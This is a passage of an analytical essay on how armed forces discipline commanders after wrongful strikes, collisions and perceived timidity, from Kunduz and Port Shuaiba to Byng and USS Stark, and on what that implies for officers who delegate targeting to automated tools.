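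The decision on criminal charges took until August 2026. Military prosecutors noted that the charity had hired armed guards without telling the army, that the vehicles had left the agreed route, and that officers had tried to reach the charity during the half hour they tracked the cars. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) concedes "serious failures" in the assessment but finds no reasonable suspicion of a crime. World Central Kitchen (2026) rejects this account, saying the army knew the team was unarmed and could see the markings on its vehicles. Britain, Canada and Australia, which all lost citizens in the strike, called the decision "shameful", according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel slammed for closing probe into killing* (2026).

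### Six soldiers at Port Shuaiba

The Army's investigation of Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait, gives little support to the idea that armies are harsher with commanders who leave their own soldiers exposed.

Shortly before the war with Iran, commanders moved a unit of Army reservists from a nearby base to a site in Kuwait to spread out their forces. The headquarters there was in effect a large trailer, surrounded by concrete walls but with no added protection overhead, according to ABC News' *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*. On the morning of 1 March 2026, the soldiers left their bunkers after an all-clear. About twenty minutes later, a drone that no radar had detected came through the roof.

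Accounts differ on how foreseeable the attack was. Military planners had thought Iran unlikely to attack the port, but soldiers who served there told reporters they had seen pre-war intelligence showing the site on an Iranian target list, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*. Other officers said two generals, John Hinson and Clint Barnes, carried out the move knowing the port lacked defences against drones. Hinson told investigators that the unit had rehearsed for an air attack and had adequate bunkers. In a statement in the same file, one soldier described bunkers without doors and troops still filling sandbags on the day the war began. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports both versions.

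The Army's investigators concluded that the commanders had made "every effort" to prevent the deaths. The readable parts of the nearly 400-page report suggest commendations and no discipline. These findings do not clear anyone, because the inquiry was not looking for wrongdoing. According to an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, an official told the agency that the Army would have rethought its approach if there had been signs of malfeasance, and it was unclear whether a misconduct inquiry might still follow.

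Lieutenant General Patrick Frank commanded all Army forces in the Middle East at the time, and the Trump administration has since nominated him for promotion to lead US Northern Command. His Senate hearing was due on 10 December 2026. Frank also held the Middle East command in January 2024, when a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Investigators later found that his command had turned down a request for more air defences months before the attack, partly because equipment was scarce.

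Other attacks on American troops did lead to discipline, mostly of lower-ranking people. All eight people punished after the 2020 raid on the base at Manda Bay, Kenya, ranked below brigadier general, according to Task & Purpose. After an ambush in Niger killed four soldiers in 2017, the Army tried to promote two of the commanders involved, even though investigators had found the troops badly prepared.

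Israel punished more senior officers after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, in which about 1,200 people died. The army chief ended the reserve service of the former heads of intelligence, operations and Southern Command, according to MCAC's *Israeli army chief fires, reprimands commanders for failures in Oct. 7 attack*, a reposted news report. However, the attack was the worst security failure in the country's history, so it is a poor guide to what happens to commanders after the loss of six soldiers.

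### The cases nobody hears about

The Kunduz and World Central Kitchen strikes became well known partly because the victims' employers could identify them, publish evidence and press governments for answers. Few families killed by mistake in airstrikes have an organization to do this for them, so officers are probably punished for such deaths less often than these cases suggest.

*The Civilian Casualty Files* (2021), Azmat Khan's reporting for the New York Times, is the nearest thing to a systematic count for American strikes. Khan obtained more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. None included a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action. This doesn't prove that no one was disciplined, because the military rejected most of the reports as not credible, and a reprimand could have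 gone into a personnel file that Khan never saw. But if discipline had been at all common, some sign of it should have appeared in the assessments.

Better figures are unlikely to come soon. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that the department had stopped funding its platform for data on civilian harm and that the senior committee overseeing the work no longer met.

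The Israeli figures are more complete but also show few trials. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, a guide to Israeli military justice that takes no position on the army's record, puts the number of soldiers indicted during the Gaza war at ten. Courts had convicted two of them, one of theft and one of mistreating detainees, but neither for a decision to attack a target. By then the army's fact-finding body had finished about 150 reviews of combat incidents. Dan Owen of Yesh Din, an Israeli rights group, said that only a "tiny" proportion of investigations over the past decade had led to indictments (Ayyub and al-Mughrabi 2026, *Israel admits its troops killed 5-year-old Hind Rajab in Gaza*).

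Two investigations that Israeli prosecutors opened in August 2026 might change this. One concerns the deaths of a five-year-old girl, her relatives and the ambulance crew sent to fetch her. The other concerns fifteen people, including medics, whom troops shot at Tel al-Sultan in March 2025. In the second case, the army had already removed a deputy commander and given his brigade commander a formal remark. The criminal investigation began about seventeen months after the shootings, so an officer who has lost his job over a bad decision may still face a criminal investigation later.

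### Why punishment is rare

Criminal law excuses honest and reasonable mistakes, even deadly ones. The Israeli prosecutors applied this reasoning to the World Central Kitchen strikes, relying on the sequence of suspicious signs the officers had seen. After the Kunduz hospital attack, General Votel, who headed CENTCOM, said the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts. Doctors Without Borders countered that a lack of intent does not settle whether the attack was a grave breach of the law.

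This explains why there were no war crimes trials better than it explains why there were no trials at all. The military found that people had broken the rules of engagement in Kunduz, and the army found a serious breach of its own procedures in Gaza. The Americans could have been charged with dereliction of duty, which requires only simple neglect. It is uncertain whether that charge would have succeeded over Kunduz, but the generals had the option and chose administrative measures instead.

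It is also hard to hold one officer responsible for a death when many people contributed to it. In Kunduz, a faulty aircraft system, an aircrew and a special forces team on the ground all played a part in the strike on the hospital. The aircrew and the ground team could each truthfully say that the hospital would have survived if someone else had done their job. General Paul Funk, who reviewed the Manda Bay attack, judged several people negligent but found that "no single point of failure" had caused the deaths, according to The Hill's *Leadership, security failures led to deadly Kenya terror attack*. Such a finding can support a dozen mild reprimands but provides little basis for a prosecution. Using a targeting tool would add a contractor and a testing office to those involved.

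Another problem is that the chain of command investigates itself. US Army Central, which oversees Army units in the Middle East, started the Port Shuaiba inquiry, although Hinson and Barnes had been acting on its orders and those of CENTCOM. Army Central's deputy commander then briefed the families. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who survived the attack, has asked for an outside investigation and counts himself among those at fault. "We just did not plan this well," he said in CBS News' *Army whistleblower alleges senior military officials ignored warnings ahead of deadly attack*. The inspector general in the Kabul case came from outside the operation, but one of the two generals who then decided on discipline headed the command that had carried out the strike.

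Formal independence may not be enough, however. According to Just Security, Israeli military lawyers answer to other lawyers, not to the commanders they advise. The fact-finding body is also separate from the fighting units. In the World Central Kitchen case, the chief prosecutor made the decision because the army's top lawyer knew one of the officers. On these points the Israeli system looks more independent than the American one, yet it has produced very few indictments over combat deaths. Critics such as the rights group B'Tselem conclude that the system exists for show and spares senior officers by investigating only low ranks. A defender could answer that most of these deaths were lawful or honest errors. It is hard to tell who is right without seeing the files.

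Outsiders seldom learn what military inquiries found or whom they punished. The Pentagon withheld the names of the 16 people it disciplined over Kunduz. It finished the Port Shuaiba inquiry in June 2026, kept the findings from the families until November and blacked out more than 50 pages entirely. It has still not released what it found about the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Israeli law makes fact-finding material privileged so that soldiers will talk freely about what went wrong. That is sensible, since an army needs honest witnesses to learn from its errors. But secrecy also makes it harder for families and legislators to press for a trial, and it leaves other officers guessing how likely they are to be punished. Officers hear gossip that reporters don't, which could make the risk seem larger than it is.

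### Can a small risk still deter?

The usual reply is that punishment doesn't have to be common to deter commanders. An officer who has spent twenty years reaching command of a brigade could be kept from rising further by a single letter of reprimand. Even if he is cleared, he may spend months under investigation with his promotion frozen. On this view, he will be cautious even if only one colonel in a hundred has ever suffered for a bad strike.

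Some of the Kunduz reprimands were a real threat to careers. PBS's *More than 12 punished for mistaken Afghan hospital attack* (2016) reported that they were harsh enough to end any chance of promotion, and The Intercept's *Pentagon denies war crimes allegations in Kunduz hospital killings* (2016) reported Votel's statement that the penalties could lead to separation from the service. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch was unimpressed and called the punishments an "insult to the dead," according to the Bangor Daily News' *Pentagon strike on hospital in Afghanistan not a war crime* (2016). The two views are partly compatible, because a letter of reprimand may be trivial as justice for 42 deaths and still make other officers fear for their careers.

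There is a little evidence that reprimands make officers more cautious. An anonymous reader of Small Wars Journal, a site about irregular warfare, wrote that a reprimand was enough to "kill" a career in a shrinking army, and that officers would stop taking the risks that urban fighting requires. This is one angry comment from someone who may never have commanded anything, but it is the reaction to expect if commanders act to protect their careers.

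Reprimands do not always have this effect. The commander of Israel's 162nd Division was one of the three officers reprimanded over the World Central Kitchen strike. A year later the division's outgoing commander, Itzik Cohen, was in line for promotion to major general, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Sagiv Dahan assumes role as head of IDF's 162nd Division* (2025). He had led the division during the war and later ran the army's operations division, according to Ynet News' *Major General Itzik Cohen assumes position as Head of Operations Division*. An Israeli officer would reasonably conclude from this that a reprimand need not end a career. American selection boards may be less forgiving, but the names of the 16 people disciplined over Kunduz are secret, so outsiders cannot check how their careers turned out.

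Research on ordinary crime also weakens the reply. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found much better evidence that people respond to the certainty of being caught than to the severity of the penalty. Officers may be different, since they have more to lose than most offenders and tend to plan their careers years ahead. But the colonel's choice should depend on the extra risk that comes from relying on the tool, which may be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that letting the duty officer approve the tool's targets on sight raises the chance of a wrongful strike during the colonel's command from 5 to 15 percent, and that one such strike in twenty ends a commander's career. Relying on the tool then adds half a percentage point (one-twentieth of ten points) to the risk that his career ends. He could easily accept that in exchange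 for a faster and more successful brigade. If every wrongful strike became as notorious as Kunduz, and half of them ended careers, the added risk would be five points, and he might well refuse.

The chance of a court-martial seems too small to affect an officer's decision, at least when he believes he is attacking a legitimate target. Damage to his career is more likely, mainly when a mistake becomes a scandal, but even then the commander may not be the one punished. In the World Central Kitchen case, the two officers who lost their posts were the major who misread the video and the colonel who approved the strikes. Their brigade commander was reprimanded but kept his job. If that pattern is typical, the colonel with the targeting tool would be safer leaving approvals to his duty officer than giving them himself.

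## Why does the US Navy remove captains so readily, and does it make them cautious?

On 11 February 2026 the destroyer USS Truxtun collided with a Navy supply ship in the Caribbean, and two sailors had minor injuries. Eleven days later an admiral removed the destroyer's captain. By contrast, no officer is known to have lost his post over the ten people killed in Kabul. If fear for their careers makes commanders keep control of decisions, the effect should be easiest to find in the US Navy, which removes captains quickly and usually in public.

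### Absolute responsibility

Navy Regulations make a captain's responsibility for his ship "absolute", unless a competent authority relieves him of it or the regulations make an exception. *The Commanding Officer* (2002), in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows him to have subordinates carry out the details, but he stays responsible for the safety, well-being and efficiency of the whole command.

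The rule also applies when a captain takes expert advice. A harbour pilot knows the local channels better than the captain, but under the regulations he is "merely an adviser", and his presence does not reduce the captain's duties. Responsibility shifts only when someone else takes control of the ship. In the Panama Canal the pilot directs the ship's movements, and in a naval drydock the docking officer takes charge once the leading end of the ship reaches the sill.

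The Army's rule that commanders answer for everything their units do or fail to do is nearly as strict as the Navy's, so the wording of the rules can't explain why the Navy removes captains so readily. Part of the explanation is a tradition that the Navy traces to a newspaper editorial about a collision in 1952. On the night of 26 April, the aircraft carrier USS Wasp turned to recover its aircraft in the Atlantic while its escorts sailed without running lights. Lieutenant Commander William Tierney, who had commanded one of the escorts, USS Hobson, for five weeks, rejected the course his officer of the deck advised and turned across the carrier's bow. The Wasp cut the Hobson in half, killing Tierney and 175 of his crew.

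Less than three weeks later, before the court of inquiry had finished, the Wall Street Journal published an unsigned editorial called "Hobson's Choice". Its author was probably Vermont Royster, who had commanded a destroyer escort in the Second World War. He wrote that accountability at sea is "not for the intentions but for the deed". He admitted this was cruel to well-meaning men, but he thought sailors would not long trust leaders who never had to answer for what they did. His argument would apply even if removals made no other captain more careful, because a crew may trust its next captain more after the Navy removes a bad one.

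The inquiry blamed only Tierney, who was dead. Time reported in 1952 that three admirals had called his turn the "sole cause" of the collision and cleared the Wasp's captain, Burnham McCaffrey. McCaffrey never became an admiral, although the carrier's first four captains and four of the five who followed him did. Michael Junge, a naval officer who taught ethics at the Naval War College, thinks the collision and its publicity are the most likely reasons McCaffrey wasn't promoted. In The Strategy Bridge's *A Tradition Older*, he argues that the Navy has misread Royster. In his view, holding someone accountable should mean making him explain what happened, as the court of inquiry did, but the Navy now calls punishments "accountability actions."

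Royster's view remains close to official doctrine. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Accountability in the U.S. Navy*, it survives in the Charge of Command, a contract between each captain and the head of the Navy. Younger officers defend it too. USNI Blog's *The Salty Millennial* (2019) urged readers to reread Royster's editorial for its attack on a society that had stopped asking its leaders to explain their failures.

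The Navy also has a more practical reason, which is that blame is easier to assign on a ship. A ship has one captain, who trains the crew and writes the orders for the watch, and a collision leaves damage that nobody can dispute. The aircrew and the ground team in Kunduz could blame each other, but a captain whose ship has hit another can only blame his own officers, and he is responsible for them.

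### How a captain loses his command

The Navy formally calls relief "detachment for cause". Under Navy Personnel Command's *Officer Detachment for Cause* (2007), the captain's immediate superior starts the process. He must explain, with supporting facts, why he has lost confidence in the captain, and an admiral in the chain of command must agree. As in the Army, the superior does not have to prove an offence, or even negligence.

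The same rules give more protection to officers below the captain. A superior can detach a captain because he no longer trusts the captain's judgement, but he cannot detach the same ship's engineering officer for failing a single inspection unless that officer was grossly negligent or completely disregarded his duty.

If the matter is urgent, the superior can relieve the captain first and send the paperwork afterwards. The captain normally moves to a temporary job on a senior officer's staff. He receives the written request for his detachment and usually has about fifteen days to reply. His reply must keep to the relevant facts, without attacking other people's motives or making countercharges. He could presumably write that a system had malfunctioned, but would have to be careful about accusing his superiors of sending him to sea with it.

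The request then goes up the chain of command to Navy Personnel Command, which decides whether to record the removal as "for cause". By then the captain may have been off his ship for weeks, and even a good defence may not get him reinstated. The Naval Inspector General's *Commanding Officer Detach for Cause Study* (2010) describes one officer who refuted the individual allegations against him but could not restore his superior's confidence, and the rules allowed removal for loss of confidence alone.

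When the U.S. Navy removes a captain, it usually announces who lost the job, who removed him and who has taken over, but not why. *Navy Relieves USS Truxtun Commanding Officer* (2026) was more informative than most such releases because it mentioned the ship's collision with a supply ship. Two days after that collision, the Navy removed the captain of another destroyer, USS Mason, during a major exercise and gave no reason beyond loss of confidence. *Navy fires commanding officer of USS Truxtun following collision with supply ship* (Ceder, 2026) calls that phrase a "blanket statement" for dismissing senior leaders. In *Navy Commodore Relieved of Duties, First In Role To Lose Job* (2026), a Navy spokesperson said the service withholds details to protect privacy and due process.

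In autumn 2026 the Navy did not announce some removals. It relieved Commander Caitlin Cunningham of the destroyer USS Michael Murphy on 27 September, nine months into a deployment that included combat against Iran, but the news came out only on 12 November. In October it removed the captain, the second-in-command and the senior enlisted sailor of the submarine USS South Dakota. In *Navy relieves commander of destroyer USS Michael Murphy*, Roza and Slayton (2026) report that two Democratic congressmen protested the Navy's silence about the submarine, which they said had struck the ocean floor. The Associated Press' *Navy has quietly fired some commanders and other officials, drawing congressional pushback* reports that the secrecy broke with a long-standing policy.

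An approved detachment goes into the officer's permanent record, where promotion boards can see it. For most captains, command of a ship is the high point of decades of service, and losing it can severely limit their later careers, according to *USS Mason Commander Relieved* (2026). The Navy was once more forgiving. In 1908 a court-martial convicted Chester Nimitz of neglect of duty after he ran his destroyer aground, and he went on to command the Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. Jerry Hendrix, a retired captain, told Task & Purpose that comparing Nimitz with today's captains is unfair, because Nimitz was an ensign, the lowest officer rank, in a small ship, and a modern destroyer costs about $2 billion.

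### How many captains, and for what?

The Navy removes commanding officers quickly but not often. Military.com's *Navy Fires Admiral Who Ran Office Overseeing Unmanned Systems, Small Ships* counted 15 relieved in 2023 and 14 in 2024, out of about 1,600. That is roughly 0.9 percent a year, close to the 0.84 percent average the Inspector General found for the twelve years to 2010. The rate seems to have been somewhat higher in between, since the Navy said in 2022 that it had relieved about 17 commanding officers a year from 2011 to 2021, according to IBTimes UK's *USS Michael Murphy Commander Quietly Relieved Mid-Deployment*.

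The figures depend on which removals are counted. Task & Purpose lists 16 for 2023, including two officers who left for medical reasons. The 2024 figure is based on public announcements, but the Navy admitted that year to three reliefs it had not announced.

Only minimum figures are available for the two latest years. Military.com had reached five by late May 2025, and Navy Times (2025) reported the removal of a submarine captain that October. In 2026 the Navy had removed at least eight commanding officers by mid-November. Besides the captains of the Truxtun, Mason, Michael Murphy and South Dakota, they were:

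- the head of a naval construction regiment;
- the commander of a ship-repair facility in Japan, whose whole leadership team went with him, as Task & Purpose reported;
- the captain of a missile submarine, named by Ceder (2026), in *Navy fires commanding officer of USS West Virginia*;
- the head of a medical command in California, named by Barrett (2026), in *Navy removes California-based medicine and readiness CO*.

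| Period | Commanding officers relieved | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 to September 2010 | 80 | Navy records, including some informal removals |
| 2011 to 2021 | About 17 a year | The Navy's own average |
| 2023 | 15 or 16 | The higher figure includes two medical cases |
| 2024 | At least 14 | Public announcements |
| 2025 | At least 6 | News reports |
| 2026, to mid-November | At least 8 | Navy releases and news reports |

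Captains of surface ships have a higher than average risk of being removed. The Inspector General put their long-run rate at 1.42 percent a year, compared with 0.76 percent for naval aviation, so a surface captain who commands for eighteen months has about a 2 percent chance of being removed early. Some removals are missing from the statistics because personnel managers can rewrite an officer's orders so that he leaves early without a formal detachment. The Inspector General's team found several such cases but had no reliable way to count them.

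Most of the 80 removals between 2005 and 2010 had little to do with handling a ship or fighting. Personal misconduct accounted for 43, of which 21 involved adultery, inappropriate relationships, harassment or sexual assault, and ten involved alcohol. Another 11 captains lost their commands over abusive or unhealthy conditions on board. The Navy removed about two captains a year for collisions, groundings and failed inspections combined, and slightly more for poor performance by the unit. The study had no category for mistaken use of force. Such a case could have been counted under another heading, but the study's examples are things like hitting a buoy, a crew member's death during work at sea and failures in exercises.

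Later evidence on why the Navy dismisses officers is patchy but looks similar. In the first half of 2024 it dismissed three commanders after drink-driving arrests. Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, who ran the Navy's programmes for unmanned ships, lost his post in 2025 over personal misconduct, according to an unnamed official cited by Military.com. Nothing suggests that any unmanned ship had gone wrong.

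The misconduct cases also show the limits of deterrence. Every captain knows that an affair with a crew member can end his career, and is regularly reminded of it when other captains are dismissed. Yet the Inspector General found that almost all of the officers removed for misconduct had behaved in ways that were nearly certain to come out. The study attributes this to overconfidence, because success had convinced them that they could control the situation. The threat of removal may have kept many other captains out of trouble, which removal records can't show. But it failed with these officers even though the danger was obvious and entirely within their control, and a flaw in a targeting tool would be much harder to see.

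### Three collisions

The Truxtun collided while taking on supplies at sea, which requires two ships to steam side by side at close range. Rear Admiral Carlos Sardiello relieved Commander James Koffi, the ship's captain for thirteen months, while the Navy was still investigating the cause. Superiors who had removed captains after earlier accidents told the Inspector General they had acted because investigators later found that the crew had ignored procedures or that the captain had long tolerated poor work, and not necessarily because of the accident itself. Sardiello may have already known of such problems, but the Navy has not published any.

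The Navy tried to go further after two much worse collisions in 2017. On 17 June the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. The captain, Commander Bryce Benson, was asleep in his cabin. His orders required the officer in charge of the bridge to call him, but the officer had not done so. On 21 August the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. This time the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, was on the bridge.

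Two days after the second collision, the Navy dismissed the three-star admiral who commanded the Seventh Fleet. Benson had already lost his command, and Sanchez lost his in October. In January 2018 the Navy announced criminal charges against both captains, including negligent homicide.

The homicide charges never reached a verdict. Sanchez pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty in May 2018, and prosecutors withdrew the more serious charges. He received a reprimand, forfeited $6,000 in pay and agreed to retire. The Navy dropped the homicide charge against Benson in June 2018 and the remaining charges in April 2019, after a military judge had disqualified the admiral overseeing the prosecutions. Benson received a letter of censure from the Navy secretary. The Navy removes captains more readily than any other service, but the deaths of 17 sailors led to only one captain's conviction, for a minor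 offence.

The McCain case comes closest to the problem of opaque systems. The destroyer had a touchscreen steering system that its sailors did not properly understand. When Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling, he ordered a second sailor to take over speed control. The crew unknowingly moved steering to the second sailor's station as well. They thought they had lost steering, and the ship turned into the tanker's path. The National Transportation Safety Board put the main blame on the Navy's poor oversight and training and also criticized the design of the controls. The Navy later decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers.

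Sanchez had not designed or bought the controls, but he was still held responsible for a crew that could not use them. A captain who learns from his case will want to know how any new system on his bridge behaves before he relies on it in crowded waters, as the argument from self-interest predicts. But Sanchez could not have refused the system, because the Navy had installed it on his ship. He could only decide how his crew trained on it and used it.

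### Are captains too cautious?

Many naval officers complain of a "zero-defect" Navy, in which one mistake can end a career and the safest course is to attempt nothing difficult. The best-known version of this complaint appears in *A Report on the Fighting Culture of the United States Navy Surface Fleet* (2021), which the retired officers Robert Schmidle and Mark Montgomery wrote for four Republican members of Congress. Of the 77 serving and former sailors they interviewed, 94 percent thought that a series of failures, including the 2017 collisions and the fire that destroyed USS Bonhomme Richard, reflected a wider problem of culture or leadership. Schmidle and Montgomery listed a paralysing zero-defect mentality among the causes, along with micromanagement and too little attention to fighting.

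This is good evidence that many sailors share the complaint, but weaker evidence that fear of removal changes what captains do. The 77 were not a random sample, and the 94 percent were agreeing that something was wrong with the Navy's culture, which is a much broader claim. The report also blamed poor training and maintenance, either of which could cause collisions even if captains had no fear of removal.

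The record of removals only partly supports the complaint. The most common reasons for dismissal are drunkenness and misconduct toward the crew, and a captain can avoid both while handling his ship boldly. But 52 percent of removals in the surface fleet came from causes other than misconduct, so captains have some reason to fear removal for a professional mistake. Officers also worry about lesser career damage that the counts leave out, such as a lukewarm evaluation. McCaffrey, for example, kept his command after the Hobson sank but missed his promotion.

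Not every officer thinks the standard is too harsh. Hendrix said he had always been comfortable with it. He was puzzled instead by how few commanders the other services remove, and wondered whether their officers behave better or are held to a lower standard.

Recent fighting also counts against the strongest version of the complaint that removals make captains cautious. The Michael Murphy launched Tomahawk missiles, escorted tankers through the Strait of Hormuz and fought off Iranian drones and missiles. Any fear its captain had did not stop the ship from using its weapons. Self-defence is a special case, however, because Navy Regulations make it a captain's duty, and the Navy punished the captain of USS Stark in 1987 for failing to defend his ship. Caution would be easier to see in choices a captain makes freely, such as whether to train at night in bad weather.

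A proper test would compare captains' choices before and after the Navy removed one of their colleagues, but nobody appears to have published one. In the Inspector General's figures, removals over accidents and failed inspections stayed at about two a year for a decade, with no sign that each dismissal made the next less likely. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence, as noted in the study.

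The study contains better evidence of a different reaction, withholding bad news. The Navy required captains to survey their crews about conditions and send their superiors an accurate summary. Many officers wrongly believed that the surveys were meant to grade the captain. In most cases where the Navy later removed a captain over bad conditions, a survey had already revealed them, but the captain had typically neither fixed them nor reported them accurately. Other captains never held the survey. Some may have been careless, but an officer who believes that a report will count against him has an obvious reason not to send it. He would have the same reason not to report that his new targeting software keeps making mistakes.

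### From steering to shooting

A captain who let software steer his ship through a crowded strait would be risking his career. If the ship hit a tanker, his superiors would ask why he had trusted the software and whether his officers had been watching. They would probably treat the software like a harbour pilot, an adviser whose mistakes the captain is responsible for. He therefore has a strong personal reason to keep a competent human on the bridge.

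A captain's reason to keep a human in charge of choosing targets is weaker. Captains rarely have the chance to kill the wrong people, and those who do kill them are not reliably removed. The captain of USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board, kept his command. A collision is also impossible to hide because two damaged ships have to return to port, but if a missile hits the wrong building a thousand kilometres away, the captain's superiors may never find out who was inside.

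The Navy could hold captains as accountable for targeting as it does for navigation. It would have to investigate wrongful strikes as promptly as it investigates collisions, and remove captains whose crews relied on tools they had not learned to use. But it could also make captains less accountable. Its regulations already release a captain from part of his responsibility when a canal pilot or docking officer takes control of the ship. If the Navy wrote a similar exception for an approved automated weapon, a captain worried about his career would have good reason to switch it on.

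## When are commanders removed for holding back?

The officers disciplined over Kunduz and the captains removed after collisions were held responsible for something their units did. Armed forces also remove commanders for doing too little. A colonel who fears removal for inaction more than blame for his unit's actions has a reason to want faster ways of finding and striking targets, and that fear could lead him to delegate lethal decisions.

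### From Minorca to Baghdad

The harshest example is Admiral John Byng, whom the British government sent in 1756 to save a garrison on Minorca from a French siege. After an indecisive battle with the French fleet, Byng and a council of officers decided that he could not help the garrison. He sailed back to Gibraltar, and the garrison surrendered. A court-martial cleared him of cowardice but convicted him of failing to "do his utmost", for which the death sentence was mandatory. The judges asked for mercy, George II refused, and a firing squad shot Byng in March 1757.

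Byng had been trying to avoid the punishment given to Admiral Thomas Mathews, who in 1744 had attacked an enemy fleet off Toulon before his own ships had formed up. A court-martial on which Byng sat dismissed Mathews from the navy. When Byng's flag captain urged him to close with the French at once, Byng refused and cited what had happened to Mathews. Byng's defenders said that ministers had sent him late with too few men and then needed someone to blame. Voltaire joked that the English shot an admiral from time to time to encourage the others. The historian N. A. M. Rodger, in *The Command of the Ocean* (2004), thinks the execution had that effect, because later captains learned that failing to attack was the one mistake they could not survive.

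American generals in the Second World War risked only losing their commands. Major General John Lucas landed at Anzio, south of Rome, in January 1944 and met almost no resistance. He built up his beachhead instead of advancing to the hills beyond it, and the Germans used the time to surround him. A month later his superior, Mark Clark, replaced him. By Lucas's account, Clark said he could no longer resist pressure from two other generals, one who thought Lucas was defeated and one who thought he was tired. Clark had advised Lucas before the landing not to stick his neck out, and Lucas's successor, Lucian Truscott, later wrote that a dash for the hills would have ended in disaster.

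On Saipan that June, the Marine general Holland Smith removed Ralph Smith, who commanded the Army's 27th Infantry Division. The division had fallen behind the Marines on either side of it, and Holland Smith blamed its leadership for a lack of aggression. An Army board found that Holland Smith had the authority to remove Ralph Smith but was unjustified in doing so, because he had not understood how difficult the ground and Japanese defences in the division's path were. All the board's members were Army officers, so Marines had some reason to discount its verdict.

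The US Navy also replaced submarine captains who sank too few ships. Clay Blair's influential 1975 history says the Navy relieved about 40 of 135 captains in the Pacific in 1942, mostly for lack of results. Junge, in *The First Skipper Problem*, could confirm only 29 of 131, or 22 percent. Ten of those left because of physical or mental health problems and 14 because of poor patrols, so the Navy removed about 11 percent of the captains for lack of results.

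Even those 14 cases are ambiguous. Four of the captains received the Navy Cross for patrols their superiors supposedly considered unproductive, and five later commanded submarines again. Marvin Kennedy was removed from command of USS Wahoo for insufficient aggression but received a Silver Star for the same patrol. Junge thinks most of these men were fighting as the peacetime Navy had taught them to. Their torpedoes also often ran too deep or failed to explode, and the Navy did not fix the faults until 1943. Some captains may therefore have lost their commands partly because of torpedo defects they had no means of diagnosing.

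Colonel Joe Dowdy's removal in 2003 is the best-documented recent case. He commanded a Marine regiment advancing on Baghdad, and Major General James Mattis replaced him two weeks into the invasion. Dowdy was accused of being too cautious, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Marine Commander Relieved of Duties*. We Are The Mighty's *What It Means When a Marine Hands Over a Sidearm During a* recounts that Mattis's staff described him as abnormally tired and "overly concerned about the welfare" of his troops.

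Dowdy blamed Mattis's deputy, John Kelly, for pressing him to drive through al-Kut although Dowdy had reports of minefields on that route. Dowdy went around the city and took the bridges beyond it, but Mattis still removed him. In Task & Purpose's *As Kelly Eyes The Door, A Look Back At Him And Mattis*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Thomas Ricks, Dowdy recalls telling Mattis, after two days without sleep, that he loved his Marines and didn't want to waste their lives. He admits he gave a poor account of himself. Some of his men thought a faster advance would cause more casualties. Dowdy left the Marines the following year.

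These commanders lost their posts because their superiors thought they were moving too slowly or avoiding the enemy. None was removed for refusing to attack a target that might have been civilian. Dowdy, for example, was cautious because he wanted to protect his own troops. The cases still matter for a colonel with a targeting tool, because having his staff check forty buildings by hand would slow his brigade, whatever his reason.

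### How common were these removals?

Ricks regards quick removals as a strength of the wartime Army. In *General Failure* (2012), an essay on the website of the Washington think tank CNAS, he counts 16 generals relieved out of the 155 who commanded Army divisions in combat, along with at least five corps commanders. George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, expected some generals to fail and wanted their superiors to replace them within months. Removal did not have to end a career, and five of the 16 division commanders received other posts, according to *MCU Speaker Criticizes Lack of Accountability in Army Brass*, Marine Corps Base Quantico's report on a talk by Ricks.

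Commanders could be removed quickly for holding back. In June 1944, J. Lawton Collins, the corps commander over the 90th Infantry Division in Normandy, toured the front on foot, found no fighting going on and removed the division's commander the same day. The next commander lasted only a few weeks. Omar Bradley, the senior American general in France, thought the division became one of the best in Europe under its third commander.

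The practice had faded by Vietnam, where Ricks found that generals almost never fired other generals. The Army sent hundreds of generals to Iraq and Afghanistan after 2001, and he found no evidence that their military superiors had relieved even one for ineffectiveness in combat. Brigade commanders were also rarely relieved while deployed. Army figures reposted on a forum as *129 Army Battalion Brigade Commanders Fired Since 2003* list 31 brigade commanders and four staff colonels relieved in roughly a decade, only one of them in combat. The hypothetical colonel would therefore struggle to find a recent Army officer of his rank who was removed from brigade command for excessive caution in the field.

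Ricks also thinks that Marshall's generals fought boldly partly because they feared removal, and that their successors became cautious once removal grew rare. The argument from self-interest predicts the opposite, that a greater risk of punishment makes officers more careful. The two are compatible if officers avoid whatever their superiors punish. Marshall's Army punished passivity, so generals who feared removal attacked.

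But the evidence for Ricks's claim is weak. *Quality Command*, a critical review in Foreign Affairs by the writer of the Army's official history of the 1991 Gulf War, points out that Marshall picked several poor commanders himself, including Lucas. Frequent changes of general in Afghanistan did not bring success, and Ulysses Grant became the Union's best general because his superiors kept him on after a bad start at Shiloh. The 90th Division's recovery could equally have come from better commanders or more experience rather than from anyone fighting harder out of fear.

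### USS Stark and USS Vincennes

Two incidents in the Persian Gulf, less than fourteen months apart, allow a closer comparison. An American warship failed to fire at an aircraft that was attacking it, and another American warship later fired at a harmless aircraft.

On the evening of 17 May 1987, the frigate USS Stark was patrolling during the Iran-Iraq War. An American radar plane warned the ship about an approaching Iraqi jet more than an hour before the jet attacked. Nobody aboard was much alarmed. Iraq was practically an ally, its aircraft flew past American ships every day, and the regional command was anxious to avoid shooting one down by mistake, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*.

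At 21:03 a radar operator asked permission to send the jet a standard warning. Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the officer in charge of the Stark's combat centre, told him to wait. Two minutes later the jet turned towards the ship, and the crew did not notice. The Stark first challenged the pilot by radio at 21:08, a minute after he launched his first missile. Two missiles hit the ship, which never fired a shot, and 37 sailors died.

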